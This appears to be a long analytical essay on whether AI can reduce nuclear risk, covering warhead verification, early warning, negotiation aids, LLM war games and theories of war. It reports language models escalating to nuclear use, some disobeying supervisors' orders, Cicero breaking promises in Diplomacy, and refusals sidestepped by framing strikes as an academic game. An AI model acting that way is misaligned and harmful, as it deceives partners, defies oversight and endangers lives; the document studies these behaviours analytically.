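The textbook example of a zero-knowledge proof is a ring-shaped tunnel with a locked door halfway round. Peggy wants to prove that she can open the door without revealing the password. She goes in by either side while Victor is not looking, and he then shouts which side she should come out of. If she cannot open the door, she has a 50% chance of being on the correct side in each round, and a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing 16 rounds in a row. Victor learns nothing about the password from watching her succeed.

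The usual way to verify a warhead is to compare it with a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, built a detector that counts neutrons from two objects through a patterned mask, which hides their shape. Counts above or below set limits mean the objects differ. In twenty laboratory trials, the detector flagged mismatched objects as often as expected from their models. The system uses no AI, and it is probably closer to use than any system that does.

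A reference warhead works for only one design, and inspectors have to trust that it is genuine. Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy propose replacing it with a neural network (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*). In their scheme, a neutron source makes the uranium in the object split and emit neutrons. These pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes, 60% of which the host has filled in a random pattern, and reach a grid of 1,024 detectors. The wall scrambles the image so that nobody can work out the shape of the weapon. The network learns from simulated examples to tell whether the object contains enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb.

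The designers of China's AI warhead inspector have tested it only in simulation. They report that it could tell real warheads from fakes, such as one with a third of its uranium missing, but they do not say how often it was wrong. It also accepts loose pieces of uranium as a warhead if the amount and enrichment match. The designers count this as a success because it shows that the network has learned nothing about the warhead's design. Inspectors might disagree, although a state would have to hand over a bomb's worth of uranium to fool the system this way. Most modern warheads also contain plutonium, which the system does not measure. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reports that the project has so far completed only its first step.

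Trust in the software may be the hardest part. Lyu and colleagues criticise older electronic systems because either side could have hidden a back door in them. A trained neural network could also contain one, and is harder to inspect than a circuit board. Lyu and colleagues propose that the two countries train the network together. This would help, but engineers in both countries would still have to convince their generals that nobody had tampered with the training data.

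Cryptography can also protect lists of weapons. A state can hand over a complete inventory in encrypted form and later unlock only the entries for a site inspectors choose, without being able to alter the rest. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) develops such a system for tracking warheads over time, since physical zero-knowledge methods often need special hardware and measure a warhead only once. However, encryption cannot reveal warheads that the state left off the list.

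### Tools that count missiles can also target them

An algorithm that counts launchers for a treaty could also help a government find and destroy the mobile missiles and submarines its rival relies on for a second strike. This may be the most serious objection to using AI for verification.

Tracking good enough to expose large violations could leave a big arsenal fairly safe while putting a small one, such as North Korea's, in real danger. A government can expose cheating by finding one illegal missile, but to disarm its rival it must destroy nearly all the legal ones. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each of 100 mobile missiles. The chance of destroying them all is about 1 in 38,000, and ten survive on average. If the rival has only ten missiles, the chance of destroying them all is 35%.

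As before, this assumes that the attacker must deal with each missile separately. But a new sensor that could detect submarines throughout the ocean would expose them all at once. Nobody has shown publicly that AI can reliably find submerged submarines, but navies can't be sure that it never will. Even if the worry is unfounded, a government that thinks its missiles are becoming easier to find may build more of them or plan to fire them sooner.

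Verification can use older information than an attack can. A count of launchers in their garages is still useful a week later, but a missile crew targeting a launcher needs to know where it is now. Morić and Korda's plan takes advantage of this difference by having mobile launchers show identifying marks to satellites at their bases, then allowing crews to cover or remove the marks before going on patrol. But Morić and Korda also look forward to satellites that watch continuously and could follow every vehicle leaving a warhead store, and those satellites could also follow missile launchers on patrol.

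China has the most reason to worry about better American tracking, because its arsenal is much smaller than the American one and secrecy has long helped protect it. Morić and Korda expect China to become more willing to talk as it grows more confident that its forces would survive an attack. If they are right, better tracking could make an agreement with China harder to reach, even if it also made one easier to verify.

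### AI at the negotiating table

Before anybody can verify a limit, negotiators have to agree on one. Researchers have tested AI in this role mostly with games and volunteers.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They make deals in private, then all move at once, and nothing forces them to keep their word. In 2022, researchers at Meta described an AI player called Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. One part of Cicero predicted the other players' moves and chose its own, and a language model then wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 anonymous online games against 82 people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. But Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, had people play about two dozen further games with Cicero and concluded that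 it won mainly through better tactics and was not especially persuasive. Other critics found games in which it promised to support a player and then attacked them, although Meta had tried to make it honest.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) describes an AI mediator called the "Habermas Machine". In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, members of small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them and chose the one with the broadest support. The members criticised that statement, and the system revised it. The groups were less divided afterwards. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, but only 56% of the time, and the human mediators were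 not professionals.

Work on using AI for foreign policy has mostly exposed problems. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, published by a team at CSIS in 2025, tested seven language models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Some models recommended escalation much more often than others did. The models also tended to recommend more restraint to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain in the same position. All seven date from 2024, and current models may well behave differently, but a diplomat who asks a model for advice still needs to know its biases. CSIS has also built an experimental program that uses hundreds of past peace agreements to look for terms that Russia and Ukraine might both accept. There is no public sign that it has influenced the talks.

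In a larger experiment, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) ran about 180,000 negotiations between AI agents whose instructions came from people around the world. Friendly agents reached more deals, while domineering ones took a larger share when they got a deal. Nicola Williams, a practitioner, lists other uses for AI in *How AI Is Changing War and Peace* (2026), such as planning for different scenarios, consulting the public during peace talks and monitoring ceasefires.

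None of these trials closely resembles talks between nuclear rivals. The British volunteers had no reason to hide what they would settle for, and they could not hurt one another if the discussion failed. A Chinese or American delegation would have secret instructions and secret information about its weapons, and would not type either into a system that the other side had built. It would also have to win support for the result at home, where part of the government may not want any agreement. A mediator that both sides could run on their own computers might ease the problem of secrecy, but not that of opposition at home.

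AI tools that help one delegation's staff are much nearer. A model trained on every arms-control treaty can draft definitions, find loopholes and work out overnight how a proposed limit would affect each kind of missile. This could save months in a negotiation that both governments want to finish.

### Why New START lapsed

People who doubt that better tools would help often cite New START, which they say ended for political reasons, not because it couldn't be verified. The record mostly supports them. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, complaining that the United States wanted to defeat Russia strategically while also trying to get into its nuclear sites. In January 2025, after years without inspections, the US State Department still had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far beyond the treaty's limits. In July 2025, Donald Trump said the treaty was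 not an agreement "you want expiring", but his government let it lapse without answering Russia's offer to keep to the limits.

Countries have monitored arms limits without inspectors before. The US Senate never ratified the 1979 SALT II treaty, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, but both countries observed it until 1986 and monitored each other's compliance mainly with satellites and other intelligence.

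But "high confidence" applied only to large violations. A year earlier, the State Department had reported that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2023. Such an excess would not have mattered militarily, but opponents of a treaty can use even a small violation that nobody can rule out to argue against it.

Verification limited what governments could agree on in at least one important case. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The two sides disagreed about other things too, but the number mattered because seismologists could not yet reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake. That year the two governments banned tests everywhere except underground, where they went on to conduct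 more than a thousand. They might have settled on five inspections if they had wanted a full ban badly enough, and better seismometers might have made the number unimportant.

Something similar could happen with New START's replacement. Successive American governments have wanted the next treaty to cover all nuclear weapons, including short-range and stored ones, but nobody has verified a limit on stored warheads. Politics ended the old treaty, but a government that wanted the broader one would soon run into verification problems that AI, neutron detectors and cryptography might help to solve. So far the demand is missing. Reuters reported that the three leaders announced no arms-control talks at Shenzhen.

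## Could AI tools make false alarms and crises less dangerous?

Governments can make a mistaken launch of existing nuclear weapons less likely without arms-control talks, and each can do much of this alone. When a country improves its early-warning system, its rivals become safer too, because it is less likely to attack them in error.

The American practice of looking for evidence of an attack from two kinds of sensor works because satellites and radars rarely fail together. Suppose each kind wrongly reports an attack on one day in 1,000. If the errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years. But errors can share a cause, such as a computer fault like those of 1979 and 1980, or a harmless rocket that any sensor could detect, like Norway's in 1995. If one false report in 100 had a cause that affected both kinds of sensor, both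 would be wrong on the same day roughly ten times as often, or about once in 270 years.

### What software could add

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could help officers judge these signals. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of known missiles, or look for odd patterns in a sensor's readings that suggest a fault. The Pentagon also plans to develop a system to combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence and find connections analysts might miss.

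However, if one program interprets both the satellite and radar signals, a single mistake in it can make them appear to agree. A careful designer would keep the two assessments separate until a person had seen both.

Software could also give leaders more time to decide. If it cut the first assessment of a Russian launch from four minutes to one, a president with about ten minutes to decide would have thirteen. Extra time for leaders lowered the risk in Barrett and colleagues' model. But the president gains those minutes only if the military does not use them for something else, such as preparing more options.

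Sensors don't measure intent, and Agahi points out that software may be good at detecting a launch but still lack the political and military context to judge whether the launch is a threat. Petrov relied partly on such context in 1983.

### Fewer alarms, more readily believed

Even a good warning system produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose a real attack comes on one day in a million and a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and the system never misses an attack. In a million days there will be about 1,000 false alarms and one real one, so any given alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being real. If software removes 90% of the false alarms, about 100 remain, and the chance rises to about 1%.

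The same calculation gives very different answers in a crisis, when an attack is more likely. The table shows the chance that an alarm is real.

| Chance of a real attack | False alarm one day in 1,000 | One day in 10,000 | One day in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm: one day in a million | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |
| Severe crisis: one day in 1,000 | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |

Better filtering therefore reduces the number of alarms and gives people more reason to believe each one. The danger of a mistaken launch depends on the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that a leader fires in response to one. If a filter makes false alarms ten times rarer but the leader becomes ten times as likely to fire on each one, the danger stays the same. It halves if the leader becomes only five times as likely to fire, and doubles if the leader becomes twenty times as likely.

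Nobody knows how much more leaders would trust a better warning system. They should still refuse to start a nuclear war over an alarm with a 1% chance of being right, but few people make that calculation under pressure. American operators around 1980 dealt with dozens of doubtful signals every year, so they had much more practice at disbelieving alarms than an officer who sees only one in a career would have.

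The crisis row is more worrying, because a well-informed leader could be 91% sure of an attack and still be wrong. The chance of an attack depends partly on how frightened the other side is. If each government sees the other preparing for the worst, each has reason to trust its alarms more, and both become more dangerous.

A stricter filter may also dismiss a real attack. A country whose submarines would survive can accept that risk because it could still retaliate. A country such as North Korea, whose small force might not survive, has more reason to use a looser filter and tolerate false alarms.

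### Missing data, deception and haste

An AI system learns from examples, but there are no recordings of a large nuclear attack. Engineers have plenty of data on test flights and space launches, so software may recognise a single missile well. Judging a crisis is harder, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that a system trained on other kinds of crisis would be more likely to miss or misread signals in a nuclear one.

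Engineers would also struggle to prove that a filter works. They would need about 30,000 days (82 years) without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur on fewer than one day in 10,000. Showing that they occur on fewer than one day in a million would take about 8,200 years. Engineers could test the software much faster on simulated data, but only against failures that somebody has thought of.

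An enemy may also try to deceive the AI. An attacker who knew how a filter worked could disguise missiles as something the filter ignores, and a third party could imitate an attack to provoke a war. Secrecy makes both harder, but it also keeps outside experts from finding the flaws first. Peter W. Singer, who writes about military technology, notes in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that protecting AI against manipulated data has proved very difficult. In Chinese war games, participants have already practiced distorting what an opponent's AI perceives.

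People may trust the software too much even when nobody is deceiving it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to prefer a machine's answer to one's own judgement. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that AI systems often seem confident when they are wrong. An analyst's trust in a chatbot nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026.

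Accurate information can lead to bad decisions too. *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes a case in which AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official takes this as possible preparation for an attack. Slovic and Lin are more concerned about psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep up with the number of victims.

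In one experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults read about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States could win. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and save American soldiers. The strike was supported by 31.6% of participants who read that it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% of those who read that it would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%, but the share who wanted one of the two rose to 40%.

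The survey respondents were members of the public, and a president with real advisers might choose differently. Still, the result suggests a danger that more accurate software would not remove. Kimball worries that commanders under pressure will choose from a list of options that an algorithm has written. If the list includes an appalling option, a terrible one may look moderate by comparison, even if every figure is correct.

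AI may also shorten the time leaders have to make decisions, though it was meant to lengthen it. Singer describes hypersonic gliders, which are no faster than ordinary long-range missiles but can steer around sensors and so stay hidden for longer. He says AI-enabled guidance helps them do this, and that they could cut a decision window of 15 to 30 minutes to under 10 minutes. Leaders in a hurry tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and had time to drop them.

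### How much AI is already in nuclear systems?

Experts give different answers partly because they define nuclear systems differently. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in intelligence analysis, planning and office work. They mention continuing work on cybersecurity for nuclear command networks. Kimball, by contrast, says the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into nuclear command and control.

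*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Isabelle Williams, Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026) covers the intelligence and cyber systems that influence what leaders believe. This seems the better scope for judging the danger, because a president who never consults an AI about nuclear weapons may still act on a report that an AI helped write.

Secrecy will make it hard for outsiders to know whether countries have built AI into nuclear command. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reported that a group of skilled forecasters gave a 20% chance that the United States would make a neural network an essential part of nuclear command by 2028 and that the public would know by 2038. The figure for China was 15%, although forecasters thought China more likely to take this step. One forecaster put the chance that China would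 do it at 70% and the chance that the public would find out if it did at only 15%, which makes about 10% for both. The same forecaster's figures for the United States were 60% and 35%, which makes 21%.

### Language models in war games

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how they handle a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and much-cited experiment in which each model made military or foreign-policy decisions for its country. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), every model escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and with little warning. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. A 2025 experiment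 with twelve newer models had similar results. Some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and models with better reasoning were no safer.

In the best-known recent experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three AI models played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could be different. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself.

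| Model | Reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached or passed the level of a strategic nuclear threat | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. No model surrendered or made even a small concession, although eight of the 30 actions would have allowed it. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

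The 95% figure, which newspapers reported widely, sounds worse than it is because it is a share of games, and each game offers many chances to escalate. The average game had about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 10% chance of reaching that level, 96% of games would reach it at least once. The figure may also include threats that nobody carried out, because Payne's scale ranks a threat of strategic attack above the use of a tactical weapon.

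A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to another rule. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. There were 46 of these accidents, and none made an action milder. They caused two of the three cases in which a model reached all-out nuclear war. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, so the 14% in the table is weak evidence of that model's intentions.

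The games also rewarded aggression. Every game had a winner, and the instructions described one leader as unpredictable and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios are artificial and writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Singer thinks such experiments distract from more realistic dangers. He argues that political leaders are too confident in themselves to hand over the most important decision of their lives, and that dictators are the least likely to do so. Researchers who examined more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none about nuclear decisions.

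Singer is probably right about the decision to launch, at least for now, but the games may still be a useful warning to an officer who asks a chatbot for options. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the different scenarios, but a model that seems restrained in a test without time pressure might give very different advice in a crisis with an ultimatum.

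An AI model's advice on nuclear war can also change with the wording or language of the question, which would make it hard to rely on in a crisis. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests nine models in a game where only one country has nuclear weapons and nobody can retaliate. Several models refused to discuss a nuclear strike when the researchers asked about it directly, but all nine took part when it was presented as a move in an academic game. The researchers then varied only the language of the instructions, and the paper's full title suggests that the models were less likely to recommend a strike in Japanese.

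### What governments have promised about human control

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp, who had recommended such a statement, call it a valuable first step. An American defence law for 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop.

The newest commitment is from the Shenzhen summit. According to the US government, Trump and Xi both think humans should be involved in major military decisions that use AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). This covers more than nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how it would work. Eight days before the summit, RT relayed a South China Morning Post report that China, Russia and the United States were trying to agree on an agenda for AI in the nuclear field (RT, 2026, *SCMP*). RT is a Russian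 state outlet, so this is weak evidence.

Singer thinks the 2024 agreement was easy because neither president would have considered letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That may be true today, but it is less certain over decades. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat to retaliate is easier to believe if no frightened human can cancel it, which gives a weak or desperate government a reason to automate retaliation. The Soviet Union came close to doing so in the 1980s with its Perimeter system, which could send launch orders after an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to take the last step.

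A government could also keep a promise of human control while relying heavily on software. For example, a president might have six minutes to approve the option that software ranked first, in response to a warning that software judged genuine. Kimball calls the principle of human control necessary but insufficient, since governments have agreed on no definitions and no way to hold one another to account. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, also lists the difficulty of verification among his principles for using AI safely. Software is harder to verify than missiles, which inspectors can count, because no government will let a rival read the code in its command centres.

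Chatham House proposes extending the 2024 agreement to every nuclear-armed state. Kimball wants a formal, preferably binding commitment and technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants states to give up plans for prompt retaliation. This last proposal would probably help most, because a president with hours to decide can ask officers to check the software's output. Outsiders could also observe part of the change, for example if a country stored the warheads for its silo-based missiles elsewhere.

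The LessWrong critique suggests an alternative, a third-party AI system that could veto a nuclear launch but never start one. This would no longer be tool AI, because it would have some control over weapons. It might stop a launch after a false alarm, but an attacker could also try to hack it. If a rival could trigger the veto, the country would lose its second-strike capability, and few governments would accept that risk.

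### Better telephones and regular inspections

Participants in the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues also judged which policies would do most to prevent a nuclear catastrophe. They clearly favoured two, neither of which requires AI. One is a crisis communications network that would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states speak to one another even after cyberattacks or physical damage. The other is a fail-safe review in every such state to find and reduce the risks of accidental or inadvertent nuclear use.

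| Policy | Cut in risk, experts | Cut in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance of adoption, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Fail-safe reviews | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| All six policies in the survey | 50% | 42% | – | – |

All figures are medians. If the two policies the experts favoured most worked independently, together they would cut the risk by 40% (0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6). The other four policies would therefore add fairly little.

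AI may have made both policies more valuable since the survey. According to Singer, convincing fake videos and voices have already misled heads of state. A secure line would let a president ask a rival directly whether a message was genuine, but only if the rival answered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

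Isabelle Williams argues that fail-safe reviews need to change because, with AI, reviewers can no longer assume that a system will behave largely as designed, that engineers can test it adequately or that human judgement is central to every decision. A review that accounts for AI would have to trace which reports and warnings depend on it, including those from outside the nuclear forces. A state can carry out such a review alone and in secret, which makes it easier to adopt than a treaty, but the secrecy means that rivals cannot tell how thorough it was.

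The low odds of adoption are discouraging, since these measures threaten nobody's arsenal. Participants thought that spending $500 million on getting the policies adopted would raise the odds. With that spending, experts put the chance at 25% for the network and 30% for the reviews, and superforecasters at 18% and 10%. By the experts' figures, spending that much on the reviews would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.15 percentage points. For a war that kills 10 million people, that is about $33,000 for each death prevented. The superforecasters' figures give about $1.7 million, though American regulators often accept higher costs than that to save a life.

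Other developments that attract more attention seemed to matter less. The median participant would not have changed their forecast if adversaries had held a summit or if missile submarines had become easier to detect.

Halving the yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe would be a large achievement, but the risk over centuries would still be high. At the experts' estimate of 0.244% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within 500 years is about 70%. If all six policies together halved the yearly risk and kept it there, the chance would be about 46%. Better warning alone would probably achieve less. If false alarms caused a quarter of the risk and AI eliminated every one, the chance would still be about 60%.

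Those figures assume that the improvements last for 500 years. Telephone lines need maintenance, reviews work only if governments want to hear bad news, and a new leader can return to launching on warning with a single order. If the six policies halved the risk for 50 years and then lapsed, the chance of a catastrophe within 500 years would be about 69%, almost the same as if nobody had adopted them.

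## Would lasting peace need an enforcer, and could a superintelligence be one?

Any government can reverse the reforms that make nuclear war less likely, so those reforms will not last for centuries unless something holds governments to them. Whether that requires an enforcer depends on why states fight.

### Why rivals fight when a deal would suit both

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two states dividing $100. They can agree on a split or fight. Fighting costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100, so it is worth $30 to each on average. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30, such as $40 and $60.

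Even when one side is stronger, there are deals that both prefer to war. If one side would win 70% of the time, war is worth $50 to it and $10 to its rival, so both prefer any split that gives the stronger side between $50 and $90. The range of acceptable deals is always $40 wide, which is what the two sides together would lose by fighting. Fearon asks why rational leaders would ever fail to reach such a deal. He accepts that many leaders are irrational, or start wars that harm other people rather than themselves, but he wants to know whether war would still happen without such leaders.

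Some prizes seem impossible to divide. In 1870, France and Prussia went to war after a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a peaceful deal exists even in such cases. For example, a lottery could give each side the same chance of winning the prize as a war would, without the destruction. But the loser might not accept the result, just as neither Beijing nor Taipei would give up its claim to Taiwan because of a coin toss.

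### Secrets and bluffing

Two sides can fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win. If both sides in Fearon's example are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of the $100 gives both of them $80. With these costs, a deal is already impossible once each side puts its own chance of winning above 70%.

The two sides could tell each other how strong they are, but each has a reason to exaggerate, so neither can trust what the other says. Some facts also lose their value when the other side learns them. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many Russians thought little of the Japanese army. Japan could not easily correct them, because explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

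AI tools could help with this kind of problem. With better satellites and inspections, each side can hide less, and good software might give both governments similar estimates of how a war would go. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders facing a stubborn opponent lowered their estimate of their chances of winning. This suggests that poor reasoning is a problem as well as secrecy, and advice from a capable AI might help leaders reason better.

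More information does not always favour peace, though. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if he really wanted to annex land in the east.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon's other main explanation applies even when neither side has secrets. He compares the situation to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can trust the other's promise not to.

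Between states, this commitment problem often involves a rising power. Suppose a war would destroy $20 of a $100 prize, leaving the winner with $80. The declining state would win today with 70% probability, so war is worth $56 to it and $24 to its rival. Both would prefer a permanent split of $65 for the declining state and $35 for the rising one. But the rising state expects its chance of winning to grow soon from 30% to 60%. War will then be worth $48 to it, so it will no longer settle for $35. The declining state could then keep at most $52, which is less than the $56 it expects from fighting now, so it attacks.

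Both sides know all these numbers, and both would have been better off with the $65 split. The rising state could promise to keep to that split for ever, but nobody could make it do so.

If the rising state's chance grew only to 50%, it would need $40, the declining state could keep $60, and there would be no reason to attack. Powell gives a general condition. If *s* is the shift in the chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that a war destroys, states that care about the long run will fight when

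*s* × (1 − *d*) > *d*

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to cause war. A large advantage from striking first can also cause war, because a state that waits risks letting its rival attack first.

Fearon thinks this logic made the First World War more likely. German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Even if Russia never attacked, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria-Hungary was vulnerable. Germany would have had little reason to rely on a Russian promise of restraint, because Russia could have ignored it once it was strong enough.

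If a war would destroy more than half of the prize, no shift in power is large enough to satisfy Powell's condition. A nuclear war between great powers would destroy far more than half, so they can live through large shifts in power without an enforcer as long as both sides have a secure second-strike capability. They may still fight because of a false alarm, or because each leader gambles that the other will back down. The commitment problem would return if a new technology let one side destroy the other's weapons before the other side could use them.

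Disarmament could also bring back great-power war. Without the threat of nuclear retaliation, war would again tempt some states, and a state that secretly rebuilt a few bombs would gain an enormous advantage. Peace would therefore depend more on an enforcer if nuclear weapons were abolished than if states kept relying on deterrence.

Powell adds that the cost of permanent deterrence can be a reason for war. Suppose two states each receive $50 a year and spend $15 on forces to deter each other, which leaves each with $35. If a war would destroy a fifth of their combined income and the winner could then disarm, an even chance of $80 a year is worth $40, more than the $35 each state has in peace. This would be a terrible gamble if both sides had nuclear weapons, but it might appeal to a state that thought it could disarm its rival with little damage to itself.

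AI tools can do less about commitment problems than about secrets. They could reveal a breach of an agreement early enough for the victim to respond. But better information would not have prevented the attack in the example, because the declining state already had perfect knowledge of its rival's forces and intentions.

### From Hobbes to the Baruch Plan

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government live in a war of all against all, and that only a sovereign with the power to punish everyone can end it. He did not propose a sovereign over states. He thought kings were always ready to fight one another, but that their subjects could still work and prosper, so their conflict caused less misery than life without any government. This argument is weaker now that a nuclear war could destroy that prosperity.

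In 1946 the United States proposed something close to a sovereign over nuclear weapons. A report by the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended an international authority that would own every uranium mine and enrichment plant. This would have made verification fairly simple, because any country with its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever the plant was for (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, added automatic punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the delegates (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

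Baruch offered to dispose of America's bombs, but only once the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded by proposing to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, according to a telegram to Washington from the American ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946). The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely, though they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

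Each side wanted the other to go first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have had the Americans destroy their bombs before anybody could be sure that no one else was building any. Baruch wanted "swift, and sure punishment", but he did not say in his speech whose soldiers would carry it out. Punishing the Soviet Union would probably have meant an American war against it.

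### Why Russell's forecast failed

The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the world needed much more than an atomic authority. The Spectator (1947) reported his view that inspection might stop countries from making atomic bombs in peacetime, but that only a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons could stop them in wartime. He hoped American threats would make the Soviet Union accept such a government. *Russell and Preventive War* stresses that he wanted the threat to work and did not recommend an unprovoked attack, though he later admitted he had been prepared for war if the Soviets refused.

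In *Der Weg zum Weltstaat* ("The Road to the World-State"), Russell forecast that the twentieth century would end in human extinction, a return to barbarism after a catastrophe, or a single government with a monopoly on the most important weapons. UnHerd (2021) dates the English version of this forecast to 1950. None of the three had happened by 2000.

Russell expected war once the Soviet Union had a large stock of bombs. Instead, each side's bombs deterred the other, and political leaders gradually accepted that nobody could win a nuclear war. A 1972 treaty limited missile defences, so neither superpower could hope to shield itself from retaliation. UnHerd also mentions that nuclear weapons spread to fewer countries than people had feared, and that in 1983 Stanislav Petrov doubted his computers' warning of an American attack. If such luck played a large part in preventing war, Russell's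 fears were more reasonable than they look in hindsight.

The failure of Russell's prediction counts more against his timing than against his general argument that rival states with nuclear weapons would eventually use them. If he was 90% sure of a catastrophic war in the fifty years to 2000, he was assuming a yearly risk of about 4.5%, and the absence of such a war is good evidence that the true risk was lower. But at the experts' median estimate of 0.24% a year, the chance of a catastrophe was 11% over those fifty years and is slightly above 50% over three centuries.

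He also underestimated how much restraint is possible without a world government. He compared nuclear weapons to the artillery that let medieval kings destroy the castles of rebellious barons. But most barons had no cannon, whereas both sides in the Cold War had nuclear weapons.

### Restraint without a sovereign

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people are in danger both when nobody restrains violence and when a single authority controls all the means of violence. He prefers a system he calls "negarchy", in which every member can check the others. His main historical example is the United States between 1787 and 1861, when the states kept their own militias, the federal army was very small, and the constitution made it hard for anybody to gather enough power to rule the rest. He thinks that states in the nuclear age need to bind one another through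 arms control instead of submitting to a world state.

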